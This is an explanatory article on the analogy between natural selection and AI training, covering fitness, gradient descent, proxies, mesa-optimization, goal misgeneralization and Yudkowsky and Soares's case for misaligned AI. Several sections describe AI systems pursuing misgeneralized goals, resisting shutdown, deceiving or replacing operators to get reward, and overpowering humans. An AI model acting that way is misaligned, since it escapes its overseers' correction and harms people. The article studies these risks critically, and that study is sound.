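# The analogy between evolution and AI training: why a trained system may not pursue what it was trained for

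## Natural selection and AI training: what is being compared

The analogy between evolution and AI training is used to argue about whether an AI system will pursue what its developers trained it for. This question belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act on their developers' intentions. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, and it produced the human brain. Yet people seldom think about spreading their genes, and many use contraception. Some alignment researchers infer that training can likewise produce a system that pursues something other than what it was scored on. Others reply that training differs from natural selection in the ways that matter for this inference.

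The analogy compares the process that shaped human brains with the process that shapes a single AI system. A separate argument is that AI systems will themselves undergo natural selection. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that selfish systems will tend to spread as companies and militaries compete and copy the designs that work. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model such selection formally and find that it can favour systems that help humans, but only while humans accurately direct their support to those systems and AI still depends on it.

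### Natural selection and fitness

Organisms reproduce, and their offspring inherit most of their parents' design. Occasionally a mutation, a random change in the genes, alters that design. Most of these changes interfere with reproduction, but a small proportion improve it. An improved design becomes more common because its bearers leave more offspring, and it may eventually replace every alternative in the population. This happens without anyone choosing it. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, a founding text of evolutionary psychology, Tooby and Cosmides (1992) compare the process to water running downhill, because selection follows from reproduction, inheritance and mutation.

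Biologists measure the advantage as fitness. In its simplest form, an organism's fitness is the number of its offspring that survive to breed. If a moth lays 300 eggs and 1 per cent survive, its fitness is 3. One of the moth's genes might come in two versions, or alleles, with allele B making its carriers harder for birds to see. If about 1.33 per cent of a carrier's eggs survive, its fitness is 4. The example starts with ten moths of each type and assumes, for simplicity, that offspring always carry the parent's allele.

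| Generation | Carriers of A (fitness 3) | Carriers of B (fitness 4) | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 | 30 | 40 | 57% |
| 3 | 270 | 640 | 70% |
| 7 | 21,870 | 163,840 | 88% |

After t generations, B's share is 4ᵗ / (3ᵗ + 4ᵗ), which depends only on the ratio of the two fitnesses. No real population grows like this for long, but a famine that killed half of all the moths in each generation would leave the last column unchanged. A difference of one surviving offspring is enough to make a rare allele common within a few dozen generations.

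An allele can also spread through its bearer's relatives, who are more likely than strangers to carry it. If the allele leads its bearer to help them, it may gain copies even if the bearer has fewer offspring. Inclusive genetic fitness is how well a gene, or the organism carrying it, gets copies into later generations, including copies passed on through kin. Writers on AI usually mean this quantity by "fitness".

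A useless mutation can also replace its alternatives by chance. But chance does not produce complex organs such as the eye, and Tooby and Cosmides call selection the only known explanation of complex functional design in undomesticated organisms.

Fitness measures how much organisms reproduced. No moth calculates it, and no overseer uses it to decide which moths may breed. In *Adaptation Executors*, Yudkowsky and Grognor describe evolution as a "historical-statistical macrofact" about which ancestors reproduced. When people say that evolution "optimised" humans for fitness, they are summarising a long series of births and deaths.

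### How a neural network is trained

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs made of many simple, connected units arranged in layers. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and the weights make up most of the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output for any input. Developers use a training algorithm to set these numbers instead of writing them by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), the network learns from examples, and the algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes.

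The algorithm needs a measure of how far the network's output is from the correct answer, called the loss. *Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a review chapter for physicists, uses the example of a network that must tell electrons from protons by the energy they leave in a detector. Each training example has a label, 0 for an electron and 1 for a proton, and the loss here is the square of the difference between the output and the label. If the network outputs 0.8 for a proton, the loss is 0.04; if it outputs 0.3, the loss is 0.49. Training means finding parameters that minimize the average loss over all the examples.

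The usual method, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts every parameter a little, in the direction that most reduces the loss. For example, a toy network might have a single parameter and output that parameter's value. If the value is 0.3 and the correct answer is 1, the slope of the loss is 2 × (0.3 − 1) = −1.4, so raising the parameter lowers the loss. The algorithm multiplies the slope by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameter. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter moves to 0.3 + 0.14 = 0.44, and the loss falls from 0.49 to about 0.31.

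In a full-sized network, the gradient is the list of all these slopes, one for each parameter. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in *Deep learning*, compare the loss to a hilly landscape in which each step follows the steepest way down. The learning rate sets the size of the step. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), too small a rate makes training slow, and too large a rate can overshoot the low point or make the loss grow. In practice, the algorithm estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, because using all of them would take too long.

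A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, is trained in stages. In pre-training, it receives enormous quantities of text and must predict each next word or word fragment. The loss is low when the model gave a high probability to the actual next word. On the usual logarithmic scale, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

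Post-training then adapts the model to its use. Developers may train it further on chosen examples, and they apply reinforcement learning, in which a score called the reward replaces the correct answer. Each output the model produces receives a reward, and the algorithm changes the parameters to make highly rewarded outputs more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward reflects which outputs people prefer. For mathematics and programming, developers can often use an automatic check instead, such as whether a proof is correct.

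Loss and reward are both training criteria. The training program calculates them, and the network need not contain that calculation. Developers can stop calculating them when training ends, and the finished model runs on its existing parameters.

### Criterion, disposition and goal

Tooby and Cosmides give the example of Susan, who salts her eggs. They would ask what preference for salt humans inherited, if any, and how it fitted the body's needs and the supply of salt in the Pleistocene, the ice-age epoch in which much of human evolution took place. They think it is a mistake to ask how salting her eggs increases Susan's fitness.

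Their correction distinguishes three things that people often confuse when they talk about "purpose". The selection criterion is whatever determines which variants an optimising process keeps. For natural selection, that is fitness. A disposition is a built-in tendency to respond in a certain way, such as Susan's liking for salt. A goal is a state of affairs that someone represents in their mind and acts to bring about. Susan's might be a tastier breakfast, and she need not think about her fitness at all.

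A system can have a disposition without having a goal. A plant, for example, grows toward the light without representing a goal. *Willpower, Human and Machine*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, contrasts such mechanical behaviour with hunger, which drives an animal to eat but leaves it to work out how in its present surroundings. A hungry person can open a fridge and eat a slice of cheese, though no gene specifies those actions.

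A typical chess program represents its goal explicitly. It assigns a number to each position it might reach and picks the move that leads to the best one, so anyone who reads the code can find the quantity it maximises. Tooby and Cosmides are sure that no evolved psychological mechanism represents fitness in this way. They accept that some mechanisms seek goals, but immediate ones such as "stay warm" or "protect your infant". They also suggest that "maximize your fitness" is probably a goal that no computational system could hold, though they acknowledge that others disagree. If they are right about that, humans are a poorer guide to AI, because developers can choose training criteria that are much easier to represent than fitness.

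They conclude that individual organisms are adaptation-executers. An adaptation is an inherited mechanism that selection produced because it solved a problem affecting reproduction, and an adaptation-executer runs such mechanisms without working out what would maximise its fitness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who brought the phrase to a wider readership, illustrates it in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* with the human taste for calories. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce and vital. Taste buds are connected to the brain's reinforcement circuitry, so eating something sweet makes a person want more food like it. Calories are now cheap in rich countries, but taste buds have not changed. Yudkowsky adds that overeating today leads to fewer dates and fewer children. He gives no measurements for this, but the example only requires that the preference has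 persisted while its usefulness has changed.

One objection to the contrast between executing adaptations and maximising fitness is that it may confuse *how* with *why*. Perhaps organisms maximise fitness by executing adaptations, as a chess program wins by executing instructions. The two descriptions predict much the same behaviour in surroundings like those of our ancestors, but different behaviour when the surroundings change. Yudkowsky and Grognor point out that if taste buds maximised fitness, people who get too many calories and too few micronutrients should begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

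The same terms apply to AI. For a language model in pre-training, the criterion is the loss on predicting the next word, and the disposition is the model's tendency to continue a text in one way rather than another. A low loss does not show whether the model also represents goals, because two networks can give the same answers on every training example but compute them differently.

### Proxies and changed circumstances

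A taste for sweetness once guided foragers to calories. The anthropology magazine Sapiens explains that sweetness in nature signals sugar, so a forager could judge a plant with a quick taste before spending effort on gathering it. Sweetness was a proxy, meaning something an agent pursues that correlated with the selection criterion during training or selection but is not identical to it. Burnham and Phelan give a similar account of dietary fat, as part of their broader argument that many modern problems arise because ancestral genes are poorly suited to industrialised life.

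Writers on AI also use "proxy" for the training criterion itself, as Bengio and colleagues do, because the objective that developers specify is an imperfect stand-in for what they intend. Developers can reward the wrong thing, or they can reward the right thing and still get a system that pursues something correlated with it. The comparison with evolution bears on the second risk, because natural selection had no intentions that fitness could fail to match.

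A proxy may do no harm as long as circumstances stay the same. In machine learning, a distribution is the range of situations a system meets and how often it meets each one. A system is out of distribution when its circumstances are unlike those in training. Duarte and colleagues' particle classifier faces a mild form of this, because it learns from simulated particles that don't perfectly match the real ones it then has to sort. People are out of distribution in a supermarket because their inherited tastes date from the Pleistocene.

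Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalize the idea in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In their example, a mouse is rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese". When the cheese is in the corner, a mouse that pursues the proxy perfectly also earns the full reward. The paper calls a maze "distinguishing" if a mouse can do perfectly on the proxy but badly on the reward.

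Suppose the total reward in each maze is between 0 and 1, and one training maze in a thousand is distinguishing. A mouse that always runs to the corner then loses at most 0.001 on average. Training is never perfect, and if it can produce any behaviour within 0.001 of the best, it can produce this one. Now suppose the mouse is moved to a set of mazes where nine in ten are distinguishing, and it loses more than 0.5 in each of those. Its average loss there exceeds 0.45, although it finds the corner as skilfully as before. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training can produce such behaviour whenever the share of distinguishing mazes in training is no larger than the error allowed.

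Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training could produce a mouse that runs to the corner instead of seeking the cheese. Their proof gives no probability for this outcome because it leaves out inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to favour some solutions over others. They also define the mouse's goal by its behaviour, so the mouse has the goal of reaching the corner if it acts as if it does, whether or not anything in the network represents that goal.

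## The argument from evolution to misaligned AI

The argument from evolution is a reason to expect trained systems to behave like the mouse that runs to the corner. Evolution is an optimising process that has already produced minds that pursue something other than what it selected for, and AI training resembles it. The best-known defenders of the argument are Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. MIRI works on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky included the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons for expecting such AI to kill everyone. Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* uses evolution as its central analogy.

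### Premises and mapping

In numbered steps, the argument runs:

1. For many generations, natural selection favoured genes that raised inclusive genetic fitness. Yudkowsky describes fitness as a "very exact, very simple loss function".
2. Selection produced intelligent beings who want other things. "Humans don't explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness," Yudkowsky writes. They pursue food, sex and much else that went along with fitness among their ancestors.
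3. Greater intelligence did not correct this. Soares points out that people can now reason about fitness, yet they did not begin to eat or have sex for its sake. "Instead, they invent condoms."
4. Gradient descent shares the feature of selection that led to this result. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online material for their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that both "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior".

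Therefore, training an AI on a criterion, however thoroughly, will probably not give it the goal of meeting that criterion. It will pursue proxies for the criterion instead, and when its circumstances change, it may do badly on the criterion while remaining highly capable.

Premises 1 to 3 describe a single history, and premise 4 carries it over to AI. The comparison pairs the parts of the two processes like this:

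| Human evolution | AI training |
|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent |
| The genome | The network's parameters |
| Inclusive genetic fitness | The training criterion |
| The ancestral environment | The training data and tasks |
| The modern world | Deployment, when people put the system to use |
| A taste for sweetness, sexual desire | Whatever proxies the system has come to pursue |

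The genome and the parameters match only loosely, because a genome guides the growth of a brain that then learns for itself, whereas a network's parameters hold what it has learned. Critics have built a separate objection on this difference. The modern world also differs from deployment in that humans made it themselves, so their own abilities caused the change that separated their tastes from fitness. An ordinary product launch may involve no such change, but Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly worried about a similar one in AI, in which a system becomes able to do things it could not do in training.

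Yudkowsky argues from the resemblance between evolution and AI training, but he also believes there are "deep theoretical reasons" to expect the same result again. He claims that an optimising process with limited resources finds high-scoring solutions before it finds solutions that aim at the score. He does not derive this claim in *AGI Ruin*, so his argument there relies heavily on the human case.

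### From illustration to forecast

The argument began more modestly, when Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) used evolution to illustrate a technical distinction in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a paper written with support from MIRI. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching and the cap itself does none.

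Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer. If training produces a network that itself plans by searching, that network is a second optimiser, which they call a mesa-optimizer. The base objective is the training criterion, which programmers specify and the algorithm uses to choose between possible networks. The network chooses between its own possible outputs by a mesa-objective, which is whatever the algorithm happened to find that worked well in training.

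Their toy example works like the mouse and the cheese. The base objective rewards an agent for reaching a door, and in the training mazes the doors are the only red things. An agent whose objective is to reach red things scores equally well there, but in a maze with blue doors and red furniture it competently navigates to the furniture. Hubinger and colleagues call this agent pseudo-aligned, since its objective matches the base objective only on the training data. They call the task of making the two objectives match the inner alignment problem, and a system whose objective still differs from the base objective is a case of inner misalignment. The outer alignment problem is to make the base objective match what the programmers intend.

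In the evolutionary version, natural selection is the base optimizer and human brains are mesa-optimizers. Plants carry out responses that selection has built in. Humans also plan, which lets them do things that are completely new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers. Because they plan for their own objectives, this new behaviour can result in very low fitness. Hubinger and colleagues give the decision not to have children as a "possible example".

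"Risks from Learned Optimization" warns in a footnote that the facts of evolution are more complicated and that its authors "do not expect our analogy to live up to intense scrutiny". The paper offers the analogy as an evocative illustration and, to some extent, an existence proof, and leaves more careful arguments for later sections. A single case can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. The paper also aims to replace "optimization daemons", an older term for learned optimizers, partly because that term came out of discussions of humans and evolution and had anthropomorphic connotations. Its framework applies only to networks that search, and it describes the conditions under which training produces such networks as "very poorly understood".

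Three years later, Yudkowsky used the same history to make a prediction. Point 16 of *AGI Ruin* is that training an AI on a criterion does not create a representation of that criterion which the AI keeps pursuing in new circumstances. He says this happened in "the only case we know about", and he considers that enough to rule out every proposal that assumes the opposite. He expects readers to reply that gradient descent is different, for instance because it has less of an "information bottleneck". He answers that they are setting aside the only observed case of an outer optimisation process producing a general intelligence. This is a fair reason to take the case seriously. But the outcome of a single case isn't enough to tell which of its features were responsible, which is why so much of the debate is about how selection differs from training.

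Soares also predicts that the failure will appear when an AI's abilities extend far beyond its training. He imagines a team called OpenMind that trains its AI in many games and simulations. The AI pursues the objectives its operators describe, lets certain characters remove it from a game, refrains from strip-mining in Minecraft and answers moral questions correctly. The team concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities extend to situations far outside its training, but its willingness to let people shut it down does not. He calls this the sharp left turn, and critics dispute that it will happen. He grants that people have a better chance than natural selection had, because they can foresee such trouble and adjust their training methods. He also admits that good behaviour in today's systems would do little to change his mind, since he expects to see it whether or not he is right.

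Yudkowsky and Soares then presented the argument to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the chapter stresses how indirectly selection shapes behaviour. Selection gave people a taste for sugar instead of a desire for energy, and people later invented sucralose, which is sweet but has no nutritional value. Similarly, developers cannot directly give an AI a desire to help people, so they reward it for outputs that people approve of. An AI with more power than it had in training might find that it can get people to express happiness by drugging them. Or it might have acquired an odd preference that it can best satisfy with something as different from human welfare as sucralose is from sugar.

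The example has since reached undergraduate teaching. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, a set of lecture notes from Queen Mary University of London, explains inner alignment using Hubinger and colleagues' terms and calls humans a "famous example". He writes that people act for pleasure, love and curiosity, and that these motives once aligned with leaving more offspring but no longer do. Hanada claims no originality for his notes, so they are evidence of how widely the argument has spread but don't add support for it. He also leaves out the warning that Hubinger and colleagues attached to the argument.

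### Why selection produces proxies

Training may not remove a wrong goal, because the goal may not be a disadvantage during training. In the maze with red doors, an agent that wants red things earns the full reward. This answers an objection listed in *Resources for Chapter 4*, on the book's website, that if an AI trained to be helpful wanted the wrong things, training would remove the fault as it removes other disadvantages.

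The same is true of natural selection, which acts on motives only through the results of the behaviour they produce. Suppose one forager eats fruit because it is sweet, and another eats the same fruit after working out that calories will help her raise children. If they raise equally many children, selection favours neither motive. If the second forager sometimes reasons badly or takes longer to decide, selection favours the first.

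For most of evolutionary history, no animal could eat for the sake of fitness. Soares notes that apes eat because they are hungry and cannot do the abstract reasoning that would connect eating to fitness. Selection could work only with the motives that existed, so it strengthened hunger and sexual desire. These motives were already in place by the time anyone could understand fitness.

This part of the explanation carries over to AI less well. A language model learns the concepts of helpfulness and honesty in pre-training, before developers reward it for being helpful and honest. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that a system can understand friendliness, and predict and imitate friendly creatures, without becoming friendly. That is plausible, since a novelist can write a convincing murderer. But it only shows that knowing a concept does not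 guarantee having the corresponding goal. Training may still find the goal more easily when the concept is already there, whereas in evolution it was not.

Proxies are also much easier to build. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, an economic study of why people want what they want, argue that selection could easily adjust the strength of a sexual urge, because some mutations strengthen the urge, others weaken it, and those that lead to more offspring spread. It would be vastly harder for selection to create an agent who knows that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2 per cent of the time, and that the figure varies with the partner's health and age. Likewise, selection can give people a liking for carrots without giving them any knowledge of vitamin A. Samuelson and Swinkels estimate that a summary of current knowledge about nutrition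 would fill thousands of pages, and they suspect it would still guide people less well than their tastes do.

Individuals could not have filled this gap by learning. Taste gives immediate feedback, but nobody has enough births to discover by trial and error which nutrients lead to healthy babies, and many generations of plenty do not show that next year will be free of famine.

### A model of when proxies do better

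Samuelson and Swinkels turn these considerations into a model. An agent has one opportunity, such as a chance to eat, and either accepts or rejects it. The agent succeeds, meaning it survives long enough to reproduce, with probability p if it accepts and probability q if it rejects. It receives a signal about each probability rather than observing it directly, and it uses the same rule to convert both signals into estimates.

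Let δ be the agent's estimate of how much eating improves its chances, and let Δ = p − q be the true improvement. The agent gets a utility of 1 from success and y from the act of eating, where utility measures how strongly the agent wants something. It eats whenever y + δ > 0. If y is zero, it eats only to reproduce. If y is positive, it also likes food for its own sake, and this liking is a proxy.

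Their central result is that fitness is highest when

E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0.

The left side is the average true benefit of eating over the cases where the agent is exactly undecided. If eating is better than abstaining on average in those cases, the agent is too reluctant to eat, and a taste for food will raise its fitness. If eating is worse, a distaste for food will raise it.

In one of their examples, abstaining always has a 1/3 chance of success, but the agent's signal about this is pure noise, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance of success from eating is also equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent observes it perfectly. The best value of y is then 1/3. If eating offers a chance of 0.4 and the noisy signal about abstaining is 0.6, an agent that wants only to reproduce will abstain. This is a mistake, because the true chance from abstaining is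 only 1/3. An agent with the taste compares 0.4 + 0.33 with 0.6 and eats.

The taste also causes some mistakes. If eating offers 0.2 and the signal is 0.4, the agent eats when it should abstain. But the taste helps on average. The agent succeeds 50 per cent of the time without it and 52.5 per cent with it, while an agent that knew the true probabilities would succeed 55.6 per cent of the time. To achieve the 2.5-point improvement, selection only has to favour agents who like food a little more, and no brain has to represent the figure of one third.

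The agent in this example is biased, since its signals suggest that abstaining succeeds half the time. Samuelson and Swinkels give another example in which the agent is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average about both options. A distaste for eating still raises its fitness, because its errors don't cancel out in the cases where it is undecided.

In the model, selection would favour wanting descendants and nothing else if the agent fully understood the causes and probabilities at work in its world. Any extra liking for food or sex would then only distort its choices, and it would do strictly better with the rule "maximize the expected number of your descendants". The agent doesn't need perfect information, as long as it interprets its signals correctly. Even an agent that misinterprets them does best with no such liking (y = 0) if its errors average out in the undecided cases. Samuelson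 and Swinkels think this would be a coincidence for an agent that faces many kinds of decision with one imperfect way of judging them.

The strength of a proxy therefore depends on the errors it corrects, and the importance of the activity is a poor guide to it. People need no special desire for courtship if they like sex and know that courtship leads to it. For the same reason, preferences can depend on context. In one example, abstaining from meat succeeds half the time, and eating it succeeds 9/16 of the time on average, whether the agent has to hunt for a steak or has one in front of it. The chances vary more when hunting, so a discouraging estimate is more likely to mean that the hunt is a bad idea. The best push towards eating is therefore only 1/8 for the hunter but 3/8 for the agent with a steak at hand. Selection could produce this difference by making it unpleasant to leave a visible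 steak uneaten. This preference would look arbitrary to an observer who knew only that meat is nutritious.

A proxy may also need to persist despite what the agent learns. Samuelson and Swinkels imagine a swamp with poisonous snakes, where each crossing carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and is otherwise harmless. Someone who crossed it daily would have about a 31 per cent chance of dying within a year, yet every safe crossing would seem to confirm that there was no danger. If a mushroom instead killed 2 in 1,000 people who ate it and made the rest ill, most would realise their mistake and stop eating it. The fear of snakes is useful because it persists even when a person believes the swamp is safe. This suggests one reason education has not replaced inherited tastes and fears with calculations about fitness.

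However, the model only partly supports the argument from evolution. Its agent wants to reproduce in every version, since Samuelson and Swinkels fix the utility of success at 1 and note that a value of zero or less would be maladaptive. They explain why selection adds other desires to this one, but not why the wish to spread one's genes is weak or absent in humans. To explain that, the argument has to rely on the point that early brains had no concept of fitness.

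Applied to AI, the model suggests that dispositions that happen to score well are useful to a network at the start of training, when it knows nothing about what will earn a high score. A network that later understood its training in detail would resemble the well-informed agent and would score best by aiming at the score. Even such a network might be dangerous. Yudkowsky argues in point 18 of *AGI Ruin* that an AI that strongly pursued reward from human operators would be lethal even with no inner misalignment, because it could also obtain the reward by deceiving or replacing the operators.

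### Contraception

Contraception is the usual example of a proxy diverging from fitness. At the 2 per cent rate that Samuelson and Swinkels cite, 100 sexual encounters would lead to two births on average. With a contraceptive that prevented 99 births in every 100, the average would fall to 0.02, but sexual desire would be satisfied equally well.

People who use contraceptives know how reproduction works and use this knowledge to avoid it. Soares considers this the important part of the example. Abstract reasoning made humans better at getting what they already wanted but did not make fitness one of their goals. He adds that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to rewire their brains so that they enjoy a meal only insofar as it helps them reproduce.

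The example of contraception shows less than it may seem to, because someone who uses it may still want children and may have them later. A single decision to avoid pregnancy shows only that the person is weighing several wants, none of which is fitness itself. Historical evidence on family size also casts doubt on the idea that people began to limit births only when modern contraceptives became available.

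In point 15 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky draws a lesson from when human behaviour stopped tracking fitness. He describes human intelligence as taking off over about 50,000 years. Farming arrived some 40,000 years into this period, and in his view it did not break the link between behaviour and fitness. He places the break near the end, during a burst of technology that included contraception. People also began to reflect on themselves more, and culture began to influence them more, so many of the conditions that had kept their behaviour in line with fitness failed together.

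At 25 years per generation, 50,000 years is 2,000 generations, and modern contraceptives have existed for only a few of them. Selection can't do much in a few generations. Even the moths' camouflage allele, with its very large advantage, needed several to displace most of its rivals. On Yudkowsky's account, an observer who watched humans for more than 99 per cent of the period would have seen them behave roughly as fitness required, with little warning that this would change. He expects AI to follow the same pattern, with many alignment failures appearing at about the same time after a sharp gain in capability.

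But the break was fast only compared with natural selection, which takes generations to respond. Developers can test and retrain a system far more quickly than selection could change humans. The comparison holds only if an AI's capabilities grow faster than its developers can notice and correct the resulting problems. Yudkowsky thinks rapid gains are likely, but the history of contraception is not evidence for that claim.

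### The weak and strong versions

People draw a weak and a strong conclusion from this history. The weak one is that behaviour shaped by a criterion may depart from it, by an unknown amount, when circumstances change. One clear case is enough to support this, and human behaviour is such a case. The weak conclusion gives developers a reason to test systems in unfamiliar circumstances, but it does not predict the results.

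The strong version is that the departure will by default be drastic and, in a very capable AI, catastrophic. Yudkowsky defends a claim of this kind. He says he would settle for a powerful AI with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, and that current methods are not on course to achieve even that. This conclusion needs several premises besides the one about proxies.

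The argument's first premise is that powerful AI will have to operate far outside its training distribution, which Yudkowsky defends in points 10 to 12. He argues that developers can't let an AI take lethal actions and then penalise it for them, so they must train it in safe conditions. They also can't let it fail a million times at an enormous real-world task. He adds that greater intelligence itself changes a system's circumstances, because it gives the system options that a less intelligent one lacked.

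The argument also requires the AI's capabilities to survive this change better than its alignment does. Yudkowsky argues in point 21 that they will, because a system that predicts wrongly gets bad results and training fixes the fault. A goal that fits the criterion in every test so far but differs from it elsewhere produces no such error. Soares compares good reasoning to a well that many different kinds of training slide into. He says the goal that the reasoning serves can vary freely, with no comparable well around the goals that developers prefer. The human record fits the claim about capabilities, since people reached the Moon without any selection for rocket engineering. It fits the claim about goals less well, because most people still eat, have sex and care for their children, even though some human behavior does not promote fitness.

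The argument also requires that the goals that emerge leave little room for human welfare. According to AI Frontiers, Yudkowsky and Soares consider it highly improbable that training would produce the very narrow set of drives that favour human flourishing in all circumstances. They compare the likely results to the peacock's tail, which nobody could have predicted from the rules of natural selection. How narrow this set is depends partly on how well developers can choose their training criteria and examples, and natural selection offers little guidance about that.

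The argument also requires that an AI with such goals act on them in ways that harm people. Yudkowsky and Soares do not assume malice. Humans destroy orangutan habitat because they want the land, even though most of them wish orangutans well. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. Yudkowsky adds that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid shutdown, because "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead".

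Finally, the AI must be able to defeat human resistance, and people must get no second attempt. Yudkowsky says most of the danger comes from the lack of a second attempt. He thinks researchers with unlimited retries would work out within a hundred years which methods succeed.

A reader could find each of these five further premises likely and still doubt that all five are true. If each had a probability of 80 per cent given the ones before it, the probability that all five hold would be about 33 per cent. Yudkowsky would put the individual probabilities much higher. Human evolution is relevant mainly to the claim that capabilities outlast alignment, and the other premises need support from elsewhere. A reader who rejects any of the five can still accept the weak version.

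## Ice cream and bear fat: predicting preferences from training

Yudkowsky uses a thought experiment about food to argue that we can learn little about what a mind will want from the process that produced it. In it, aliens study human evolution closely. They know that energy-rich food helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce, so they conclude that humans crave sugar and fat. They may even work out that humans crave salt, because the body has to stay about as salty as it was in the ancestral environment. They therefore predict that people will want to eat raw bear fat covered with honey and sprinkled with salt flakes, but people buy ice cream instead.

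AI developers are in a similar position to the aliens because they know which criterion they used to train a system. In Yudkowsky's view, even very detailed knowledge of this kind would not let them predict what the system would do if it got the chance to control the future.

### How the example changed

In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), Yudkowsky called a scoop of ice cream a superstimulus, "containing more sugar, fat, and salt than anything in the ancestral environment". A superstimulus triggers an inherited response more strongly than the things the response evolved for. He made the same claim years later in an interview on the podcast Bankless, which the alignment researcher Quintin Pope answers at length in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). In the interview, Yudkowsky said that natural selection shaped people to want strawberries,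 honey and freshly cooked gazelle, and that ice cream then suited their taste buds better than any of these.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, objected that the claim about sugar, fat and salt is false. Foragers had honey and animal fat, and honey poured over fat is both sweeter and fattier than ice cream. Honey is about 82 per cent sugar, and animal fat is about 100 per cent fat, with a little salt.

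| Food | Sugar | Fat | Salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | 20% | 10% | 0.08% |
| Half honey, half animal fat | 41% | 50% | 0.075% |
| 30% honey, 70% animal fat | 25% | 70% | 0.105% |

The last mixture exceeds ice cream in all three. Some foragers could also have added salt from sea water or natural deposits.

Yudkowsky conceded the point, saying "Somehow I never thought about it that way," but he thought the analogy survived and had, if anything, become more meaningful. Humans had ended up preferring ice cream, which did not exist in the ancestral environment and lacks many of the micronutrients their ancestors got without trying. Its appeal also depends on properties such as being cold rather than melted, and nothing obvious about ancestral life would have led anyone to expect that. He admitted that this version was harder to explain to a general audience.

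The objector later claimed some of the credit for the combination of honey, fat and salt, but could not remember who chose bear fat. Yudkowsky used the dish in a tweet and then in chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

In the 2007 version of the example, ice cream succeeded because it had more of what people crave, so anyone who knew about the cravings could have predicted its success. In the corrected version, people prefer ice cream even though it has less sugar and less fat than a food their ancestors could have made. Someone who knew only about the cravings would wrongly predict that people would prefer the food with more sugar and fat.

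### Why past choices leave preferences open

The aliens go wrong because many different preferences would have produced the same behaviour in the past. Suppose they describe human taste by a rule f, which scores each food by adding its percentages of sugar and fat:

f = sugar + fat

Adding the percentages of sugar and fat gives ice cream a score of 20 + 10 = 30 and the equal mixture of honey and fat a score of 41 + 50 = 91. The aliens might suspect that sugar and fat are worth more together than apart, and multiply the percentages instead. Ice cream would then score 200 and the mixture 2,050, which would make the aliens more confident that humans would prefer the mixture.

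But human taste might really follow another rule, g:

g = sugar + fat + k × c

Here c is 1 if the food is frozen and creamy and 0 otherwise, and k is how much people like or dislike that quality. No ancestral food was frozen and creamy, so c was always 0, and each ancestral food got the same score under both rules. The table compares the rules for two possible values of k, using invented figures for fruit and meat.

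| Food | Sugar | Fat | f | g if k = 70 | g if k = −20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe fruit | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fatty meat | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Honey | 82 | 0 | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| Honey and fat | 41 | 50 | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| Ice cream | 20 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 10 |

Ice cream wins if k is greater than 61 and loses if k is smaller. The aliens could observe every meal any forager ever ate and still not learn whether k is above or below 61. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several hypotheses that make different predictions about new cases. The mouse that learned to run to the corner is another example, since running to the corner and running to the cheese were hardly distinguishable in its training mazes.

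Selection could not have favored any particular value of k, because k made no difference to anyone's survival. k would still have some value, as a by-product of how tongues and brains work. One hypothesis from the forum discussion is that people have an inherited aversion to food that tastes too sweet. Melted ice cream and lukewarm cola taste sickly, and chilling them dulls the sweetness without removing the sugar. If the hypothesis is right, cold lets people get past a safeguard that worked well enough before freezers existed.

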